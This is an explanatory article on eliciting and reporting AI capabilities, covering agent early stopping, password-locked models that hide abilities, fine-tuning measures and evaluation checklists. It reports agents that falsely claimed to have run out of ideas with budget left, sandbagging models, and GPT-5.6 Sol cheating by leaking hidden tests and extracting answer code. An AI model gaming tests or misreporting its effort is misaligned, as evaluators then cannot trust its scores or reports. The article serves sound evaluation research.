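In June 2026, researchers studied early stopping directly. They asked an agent to learn a judge's hidden preferences about poems. The agent wrote a prompt for a second model, which produced poems for the judge to score. Each score used one unit of a fixed budget, and the agent's result depended on how much the judge liked poems from its final prompt. In most of the experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was both agent and judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems.

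The group distinguished two reasons for a poor result. An agent may make little progress with each score it buys from a judge (low efficiency), or it may stop with much of its budget unspent (low propensity to continue). When the group raised the budget, the agents bought more scores but used a smaller share of the budget. The group then tried several changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Telling the agent that a near-perfect result is possible, with general advice on how to search | More progress per judge's score, without buying more of them |
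| Saving each submission and telling the agent to work harder | Most agents said that they had run out of ideas and stopped buying scores |
| Refusing to run the final test until the agent had spent 95% of the budget | The agents spent nearly everything, much of it on retesting old prompts |
| Starting a fresh agent after each submission, with a summary and the earlier files | More of the budget used, and much better results |
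| Condensing the conversation every 40,000 tokens | More of the budget used, and much better results |

The prompt and the fresh starts together roughly doubled the result at every budget. In 13 of the 15 runs with the instruction to work harder, the agent claimed to have reached the limit, with more than half the budget left on average. Fresh starts and condensing also helped at a budget of 1,000 scores, which agents nearly used up even without them. At that budget, agents with fresh starts and condensing used about 2.4 times as many tokens as agents with the prompt alone, apparently because they analysed each result more.

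The effect of the prompt is harder to interpret. The prompt included the information that a score of about 9 was achievable and that 4 was far from the best. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000, this information alone raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the group's scale. But many real users couldn't provide it, because someone tackling such a problem for the first time wouldn't know what score was achievable, whereas fresh starts don't require this knowledge. The study covers one artificial kind of task with five judges, so it shows that these changes can have large effects but not that agents usually perform at half their ability.

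Kwa and colleagues found that most of their models stopped improving far below the maximum number of tokens. A curve of performance against tokens can flatten because the model can't solve any more tasks or because it ends its runs early. If many failed runs end with most of the budget unspent, the evaluator should try a fresh start or a condensed conversation before concluding that more tokens don't help.

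### Models built to hide an ability

Evaluators normally don't know how well a model could do, so they can't tell how much of its ability a method has recovered. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in a password-locked model, which they train to perform well when a password appears in the prompt and badly when it doesn't. They then use the score with the password as the target and test which methods come close to it without the password.

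*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the locked ability, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, often worked too, though less reliably. It needs someone who can judge the answers, but no demonstrations.

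*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared a wider range of methods and added a model that was harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes how such a model works. After the password training, a further step, circuit-breaking, trains the model so that its internal calculations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing.

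Besides fine-tuning and few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt), *The Elicitation Game* tested prefilling and activation steering. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In activation steering, the tester adds numbers to the model's internal calculations while it runs, to push it towards a type of behaviour.

Fine-tuning worked best. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons, few-shot prompting and prefilling also recovered much of the hidden ability, especially in combination, while steering did little. On programming tasks, only training recovered ability in the circuit-broken model, either on good demonstrations or on examples that taught it not to refuse. Prompting may have been enough only for the multiple-choice questions because they need a single letter as an answer, while a program needs many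 correct steps in a row.

Password-locked models, like ordinary under-elicited models, can do something that the usual prompt doesn't bring out, but the ability is hidden in a different way. A locked model has a complete skill behind a single switch that researchers installed by fine-tuning, so it makes sense that more fine-tuning can undo it. A model that plays chess badly in a chat window may have many small problems, such as an unfamiliar format, a habit of answering too soon and a real weakness in endgames, and no single change will fix them all. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training or their own reasoning during the test.

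Locked models are therefore more useful for identifying weak methods than for confirming that a method is strong. If a method can't recover an ability the model is known to have, an evaluator has little reason to trust it on a model whose ability is unknown. METR suggests running the whole evaluation on a locked model and checking that the lock doesn't change the final score. If it does, the evaluator should add fine-tuning or report that the procedure can miss hidden abilities.

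### When fine-tuning reveals an ability and when it teaches one

If a model scores 20% before fine-tuning and 70% after it, the training may have brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. The type of training doesn't show which happened. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on either demonstrations or rewards may just make existing behaviour more reliable.

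One approach is to limit how much training can change the model. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it.

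A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is very little room for a new skill, so most of what the task requires must already have been in the model's other weights. But closing half of the gap doesn't necessarily mean supplying half of the skill, because if the original model lost many points by giving answers in the wrong form, a small change could recover those points without improving its reasoning. "Up to half" also describes the best case, not the typical one.

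Another approach is to measure how much information the model takes from the training data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes excess description length (EDL) for this. Each answer yᵢ to a question xᵢ costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The evaluator adds up the costs as training proceeds, always using the model as it was before it saw the example, and subtracts what the same answers would cost with the final model:

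EDL = Σ [−log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁)] − Σ [−log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θₙ)]

Here θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights before example i, and θₙ for the weights after all n examples.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to four-option questions a probability of 25%, a loss of 2 bits per question. After one example, the probability rises to 90%, a loss of 0.15 bits per question, and stays there. The model has taken in about 1.8 bits, roughly what it needs to learn what kind of answer the test requires. Suppose a second model also reaches 90%, but only after 1,000 examples, during which its loss averages 0.9 bits per question above its final level. It has taken in about 900 bits. Although the two models finish with the same accuracy, the first almost certainly had the skill beforehand, and the second probably learned much of it from the examples.

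*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading and science questions. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and a few bits from a single example were often enough to achieve a large part of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments in the paper linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

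The same training can also affect models very differently. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion parameters. Versions of the same model with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of such solutions. This is probably because the large model could already reason this way and the small ones couldn't, although large models may also need fewer examples to learn something new.

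There is no sharp line between drawing out a skill and teaching it, because a model can have part of a skill, but an evaluator can still collect useful evidence. If the untuned model sometimes succeeds over many attempts, the training probably made an existing ability more reliable. If the model improves after a few dozen examples, on problems unlike those examples, it probably had the skill before. If it needs thousands of examples and improves only on similar problems, the training probably taught it something. A negative result is weaker evidence, since the chess experiments showed that a model fine-tuned on a poor input format can perform worse than an untuned model given a better one.

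An evaluator who wants to describe the abilities a model already has should separate fine-tuning that reveals an ability from fine-tuning that teaches one. The distinction matters less when bounding what a capable actor could do with the model, because that bound should include any fine-tuning of either kind that the actor could afford.

### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator can reasonably stop when several different kinds of methods no longer raise the score. The slope of the scaling curve at the token cap shows only whether more tokens would help, and ten rewordings of one prompt test only one idea. It is better to try a different prompt structure, a different scaffold, fresh starts and fine-tuning, and to measure each on held-out tasks. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a gain would justify more work, and make the held-out set large enough to detect it.

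The remaining failures are a second source of evidence. The cycle in METR's guidelines ends when the evaluator has dealt with all the fixable failures and either every other major type or the top five causes, with new types still appearing after that. How much the score could still rise depends on the share of failures that are fixable. If a model scores 60% and half of its failures are fixable, fixing them could raise the score by up to 20 points. An evaluator who reads 30 randomly chosen failures and finds none that are fixable can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% are, which in this example still leaves room for a rise of up to about four points.

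A second team can check the first team's judgement. METR's example protocol includes the question of whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the score, and the most convincing way to find out is to have one try. The second team should work without seeing the first team's prompts and scaffold, or it will probably repeat the same ideas. Even then, two teams that have read the same papers may overlook the same technique.

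METR's early tests of o1 ended too soon because METR had only about ten days of access. Small changes to the scaffold were still producing substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR couldn't give a confident upper bound on the model's abilities.

Passing all these checks still wouldn't prove that the model can do no better. METR asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. It concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce large gains within a week. The circuit-broken model in *The Elicitation Game* shows how completely the checks can fail. It has a hidden programming skill that anyone who knows the password can get with a single prompt. Suppose two teams test its programming without knowing the password or having permission to fine-tune it. None of their prompts or steering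 methods raises the score, and the wrong programs look like ordinary mistakes, so the teams agree that the model can't program.

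## Reporting elicitation effort alongside the score

Two teams that overlook a hidden programming skill can still publish an accurate report if they state that they tried prompts and steering, had no permission to fine-tune, and got no working programs from the model. A reader then knows that fine-tuning might change the result. If the teams publish only a score of 0%, the reader has to guess what they tried.

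A published score estimates one value of S(M, T, P, e). Someone who sees only the number and the model's name knows neither P nor e, and often has only a rough idea of M.

### What a report should contain

| Item | What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier and test dates | The same name can refer to different versions |
| Prompt and input format | Full text, with one complete example | A poor format can hide an ability |
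| Scaffold and tools | Name, version, settings and any changes to the code | The scaffold controls what the model sees, remembers and can do |
| Reasoning setting | The setting for each model | It changes how long the model works on each answer |
| Tokens | Cap per call and per run, tokens used, share of runs that hit the cap | Shows whether the limit may have held the score down |
| Attempts and feedback | Runs per task, submissions per run, what the model learned after each, which one counted | Separates a first answer from a search with an answer key |
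| Assistance | Everything supplied that the model would otherwise have to work out | The more help the model gets, the less of the task the score covers |
| Variants tried | How many prompts, scaffolds and settings, and how and on which items the evaluator chose | The best of many looks better than it is |
| Staff time | Hours of tuning for each model | Uneven tuning can look like a difference between models |
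| Cost | Total and per task, with prices and their date | Shows who could afford this performance |
| Excluded runs | Number, reason, and the score with and without them | Exclusions can move the score by many points |
| Uncertainty | An interval, and whether it covers new tasks or only reruns | Shows which differences could be chance |
| Second level of effort | The score on the same tasks with clearly more or less effort | One point can't show how much effort matters |

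A model's name often doesn't identify the exact version tested, because some providers use a plain name for whichever version is current. Starace used dated names for such models, but he could identify Google's preview model only by its preview name. When there is no dated name, the test dates are the best available clue to which version answered. Starace also calculated costs from logged tokens and the providers' rates, and noted that the result differs from the amount billed. A report should state which of these figures it gives and include the token counts, since prices change.

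Nobody can reconstruct the number of discarded prompts or the hours of tuning from published code, so evaluators have to record both as they work. One sentence in the report is often enough. Kwa and colleagues disclosed how unevenly they had tuned their models in little more than a sentence.

A report that excludes tasks should state the rule for excluding them as well as the number excluded. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it examined only failures, so a faulty task that let a model pass by accident would not have been excluded. GPT-5's horizon also rose by 28%, so the exclusion did not change how the two models compared.

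The physics benchmark *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a second level of effort can add to a score. Its 190 questions require a model to extract quantities from simulated measurements of materials. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an answer that is off by a typical experimental error earns 0.5. When the data came as text in the prompt, the best model averaged 0.34. With a Python interpreter, and in some tests ReAct as well, the best result was 0.46. A program that a graduate student wrote over three days scored 0.45.

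A reader who saw only the first result would conclude that the best models are well behind simple analysis code, while one who saw only the second would conclude that they match it. Readers could not have predicted the second result from the first, because the tools helped Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 a lot but Qwen3 only a little. The tool runs also supplied the data as table files, so part of the gain may come from the change in format.

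### How to count runs that break the rules

In June 2026, METR (2026) got three very different time horizons from the same set of runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. On some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

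| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the evaluator excludes the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. This is often too harsh, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to succeed without it. Excluding those attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. Counting them as successes measures whether the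 model can pass by any means, which may interest a security team but is poor evidence of skill at software engineering.

Excluding the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. That is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The rule for scoring cheating runs can change a model's ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a figure of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A figure of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both, but a fair comparison would also have to count the other models' cheating runs as successes.

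The rule for scoring cheating runs mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting them as successes raised its horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator can't tell in advance how much the rule will matter for the next model, so every report should state the rule and give the score under at least one alternative.

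How the evaluator looks for cheating also affects the score, since unnoticed cheating counts as success. For the earlier model, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 runs, then rescored the clear cases by hand. A report should describe such a search and give the number of runs it flagged. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could rerun the affected tasks with an explicit ban on the exploits, which might recover some of the missing data.

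METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### A curve, explicit choices and matched budgets

McFadyen and colleagues end their June 2026 study for the UK AI Security Institute with three recommendations on reporting. The first is to publish a curve of performance against computation instead of a single score. Both ends of the curve matter for safety work, because the high end is evidence of what a well-funded actor could achieve and the low end shows what someone with few resources could.

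The second recommendation is to treat protocol choices as part of the evaluation's design and report them. McFadyen and colleagues' own methods section does this well. It gives the reasoning settings ("xhigh" for Anthropic's models, "high" for OpenAI's), the 90-minute limit on each model call, and the fact that the token budgets exclude the judge's tokens. It also reports that they reran every run that hit the time limit, so slow answers didn't count as failures. They warn that their scores outside the security tests aren't directly comparable with published results, because they used subsets of the tasks and larger budgets.

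The third recommendation is to compare generations of models at the same budgets across a wide range, because a low fixed budget can hide progress. A report might give every model's score at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens.

Equal token budgets don't always allow equal amounts of work, because some setups use more tokens per action. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through an OpenAI interface that couldn't generate several alternative answers in one request. The scaffold therefore used more tokens per action than it did with models run through the other interface, and METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest up to then. METR warns against comparing absolute token use between models for this reason. An evaluator can plot scores against dollars as well as tokens and check whether the ranking stays the same.

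Published limits also come in different units, including turns, hours and output tokens. To compare their budgets with common practice on two of the benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate how many tokens their own models had used by the time they reached the published limit. Later researchers could skip this step if every report included total tokens.

### What evaluation papers leave out

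Most published evaluations omit several items on the checklist. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to sort through 112,303 records and identified 18,574 papers that test named language models on applied tasks. The papers date from 2022 to 2026 and mainly cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Machine-readable full text was available for 4,766 of them.

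Gringras and Salahshoor introduce the term "publication elicitation gap" for the distance between what current AI systems can do and what the literature reports about older, cheaper and less thoroughly elicited ones. The number they calculate is narrower:

gap = ECI(best model available on the test date) − ECI(best model the paper tested)

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The first version of the audit put the median gap at 10.85 points. The revised version puts it at 10.45, based on the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Starace says the median covers 4,766 papers, but that is only the number with full text.

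The gap measures the age and tier of the models that researchers choose, not how well they elicit those models' abilities. For each benchmark, the index takes a model's best score across all the settings in Epoch's data, so it doesn't depend on how a particular paper ran the model. A team gets a gap of zero if it tests the best available model with reasoning switched off and no tools, and a large gap if it builds an excellent scaffold for last year's model. The measure is useful, but it differs from an elicitation gap that compares two scores for one model on the same tasks.

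The size of the gap also depends heavily on when each team ran its tests, and only 18.4% of the full texts give a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points if they assume no delay and 3.83 if they assume a year. Among the 746 usable papers that state a date, the median is 3.52. Those papers aren't a representative sample, since 28% of medical papers give a date and only 5% of coding papers do. Still, the headline figure could be several points too high because most papers don't give a test date, which would have taken only a few words to report.

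The audit separately checks whether papers disclose their elicitation settings. The percentages below are for full texts and count only papers to which the item applies.

| Item | Papers that disclose it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

The last figure rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those published in 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite an earlier audit of 159 studies in leading medical journals, which found that 96.9% gave the model version but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

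The check covers only whether a paper discloses its elicitation setup, not how good the setup was. A paper can therefore pass by reporting "no examples, no tools, reasoning off", even if it measured the model badly, or fail because it left an excellent setup undescribed. Measuring how much weak elicitation lowers published scores would require rerunning the tests from a sample of the papers with the original models and a stronger protocol. Running newer models under the original protocol would show the effect of model choice. Gringras and Salahshoor leave such replications to later work.

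Their only worked example doesn't separate the two effects either. It lowers a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9% through nine downgrades of the setup. The three downgrades based on direct measurements also change the model, and the other six are estimates from other studies.

### A chess report worked from published results

In October 2026, Lesort and colleagues published a table of results for their original, unoptimised chess prompt. The table covers much of the checklist, and four of its nine models are enough to show what such a table can and can't establish.

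| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning setting | medium | low | low | low |
| Cap on output tokens per call | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Output tokens used per call | 944 | 14 | 1,529 | 8,227 |
| Cost per 1,000 calls | $9.16 | $0.17 | $1.92 | $1.68 |
| Illegal answers | 0.2% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Puzzles solved | 55.4% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 31.9% |

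Token counts matter more here than the names of the settings. At the "low" reasoning setting, Flash Lite used 14 tokens per call, Luna used 1,529 and Muse Spark used 8,227. GPT-4o Mini, which has no reasoning mode, used 12, so 14 tokens is about the length of a bare answer and Flash Lite apparently didn't reason. A report that gave only the settings would suggest that the first three models used similar amounts of reasoning.

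Flash scored 29.1 points higher than Flash Lite on the puzzles, but the two runs also differed in reasoning setting and in how much text the model wrote before answering, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the model. Token count alone doesn't explain the ranking, because Muse Spark used almost nine times as many tokens as Flash and solved far fewer puzzles.

Also testing Flash at low reasoning effort and Flash Lite at medium would separate the effect of the model from the effect of effort. Suppose Flash solved 35% at low and Flash Lite solved 40% at medium.

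| | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite | 26.3% | 40% (invented) | 13.7 points |
| Flash | 35% (invented) | 55.4% | 20.4 points |
| Gain from the better model | 8.7 points | 15.4 points | |

With these numbers, reasoning would account for more of the 29.1-point gap than the model if the effect of reasoning is measured on Flash, and for slightly less if it is measured on Flash Lite, because reasoning would help Flash more. No single split of the gap is correct, so the report should give all four scores. It should also give the tokens used in each condition, because "medium" may mean different amounts of reasoning for the two models.

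A third extra condition would raise Flash's cap from 1,024 tokens to 4,096 to test whether the score rises. Flash's calls average 944 tokens, so if the cap includes reasoning, at most a fifth of them can have used fewer than 624. Lesort and colleagues set the caps after preliminary tests to avoid cutting answers off, and the 0.2% rate of illegal answers suggests that they succeeded, but Flash might have reasoned for longer with more room. The share of calls that reach the cap would be more informative than the average.

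Flash cost 54 times as much per call as Flash Lite and about 26 times as much per solved puzzle. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from a higher price per token and how much from the extra tokens, so a reader can't work out what Flash would cost at low reasoning.

The uncertainty in the table measures only variation between reruns. Flash's score has a standard deviation of 0.58 points over three runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5's has one of 0.00. Haiku's score is still uncertain because the choice of 559 puzzles gives it a standard error of about 1.4 points. The same error for Flash is about 2.1 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 51% to 60%. The 0.2-point difference between Luna and Muse Spark is too small to rank them.

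The missing conditions would be cheap to run. Each puzzle takes between one and five calls, so three runs on all the test puzzles take at most 8,385 calls. Even at Flash's medium-reasoning cost, that is no more than $77 per condition, compared with about $800 for the whole study.

### What METR, developers and the EU's code provide

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers much of the checklist. Besides describing the token budget, the faulty tasks and the cheating rule, it plots time horizon against tokens used. The plot shows only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens. The report also gives a horizon of under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical.

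The same report lists what METR took on trust. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and METR states that it didn't verify this. If the assurance were wrong, the measured horizon could be much too low, so readers need to know that the result depends on it.

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In its November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute found flexible token limits in tests of hacking skills and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 is informative about an attacker who is willing to keep trying, but without pass@1 beside it, a reader can't tell how much the extra attempts added. Some developers publish more on ordinary benchmarks. DeepSeek reported V4.1-Flash's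 scores at many reasoning settings, and OpenAI has published the effect of two scaffold settings on ARC-AGI-3.

In Europe, the main text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. The code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Act's rules for such models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to request information or recall a model began a year later.

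The code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and its examples of what a company can adapt include test-time computation, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. According to the law firm BCLP, companies that sign the code must also give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. The office can judge whether elicitation was state of the art only if that report describes the effort in detail. Submitting the report doesn't make it public, so outside readers may still have only the system card.

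### Cost, secrecy and a minimum version

Full disclosure can be expensive. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a frontier reasoning model at high effort can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company. A university group that can barely afford one level of effort may be unable to pay for a higher one, but it can add a lower one. A second run with a tenth of the tokens adds only about 10% to the bill, and it can also use a sample of the tasks. If the two settings give different results on 40% of 150 puzzles, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about five points, small enough to detect a 20-point effect.

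Testing at a lower level of effort doesn't show how much further the score could rise, so it suits a study of ordinary use better than a test for dangerous capabilities. Most of the other items only need to be written down, so cost is a good reason to skip the highest budgets but not to omit the settings of completed runs.

Evaluators can justify withholding exact prompts, test questions and code. Published questions can end up in training data, a prompt that draws out dangerous knowledge could help an attacker, and a developer's scaffold may be a trade secret. These reasons rarely justify withholding the number of attempts, the reasoning setting or the count of excluded runs. One exception is a detailed curve of score against effort for a dangerous task, which an attacker could use to estimate the budget needed. The evaluator can give that curve to a regulator or an independent evaluator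 and publish only that it exists.

Confidentiality agreements can also limit what an outside evaluator publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Other evaluators should disclose their terms just as openly. They should also name the kinds of information they withheld, so that readers can tell whether a method is missing from the report because it wasn't tried or because it's confidential.

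For authors with little space, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, with a core of three items: the exact model, whether the claim concerns frontier models or a cheaper tier, and whether reasoning was on. The core takes about 500 characters. A companion document instead sets the minimum as the model and the test date, and they haven't yet reconciled the two. Either minimum would improve on current practice, but even together they don't give readers enough to interpret a score. Two reports could satisfy both and still differ in whether the model had one attempt or a hundred and whether it had an answer key.

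A better minimum adds tokens, attempts, feedback, assistance, tuning, exclusions, uncertainty and one other level of effort. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it fits in a paragraph:

> Gemini 3.5 Flash, tested at medium reasoning on [dates], solved 55.4% of 559 Lichess puzzles (95% interval 51% to 60%; average of three runs). The model received each position in FEN with a list of legal moves and had one attempt per position, with no tools or feedback. It used an average of 944 output tokens per call, with a cap of 1,024, and 1,000 calls cost $9.16. The prompt was one untuned sentence, but FEN was chosen after early trials. [Number] calls were excluded. At low reasoning, the model scored [score] on the same puzzles.

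The three items in square brackets aren't in the baseline table. The evaluator could take the dates and the number of excluded calls from the logs, but would have to rerun the puzzles to get the score at low reasoning.
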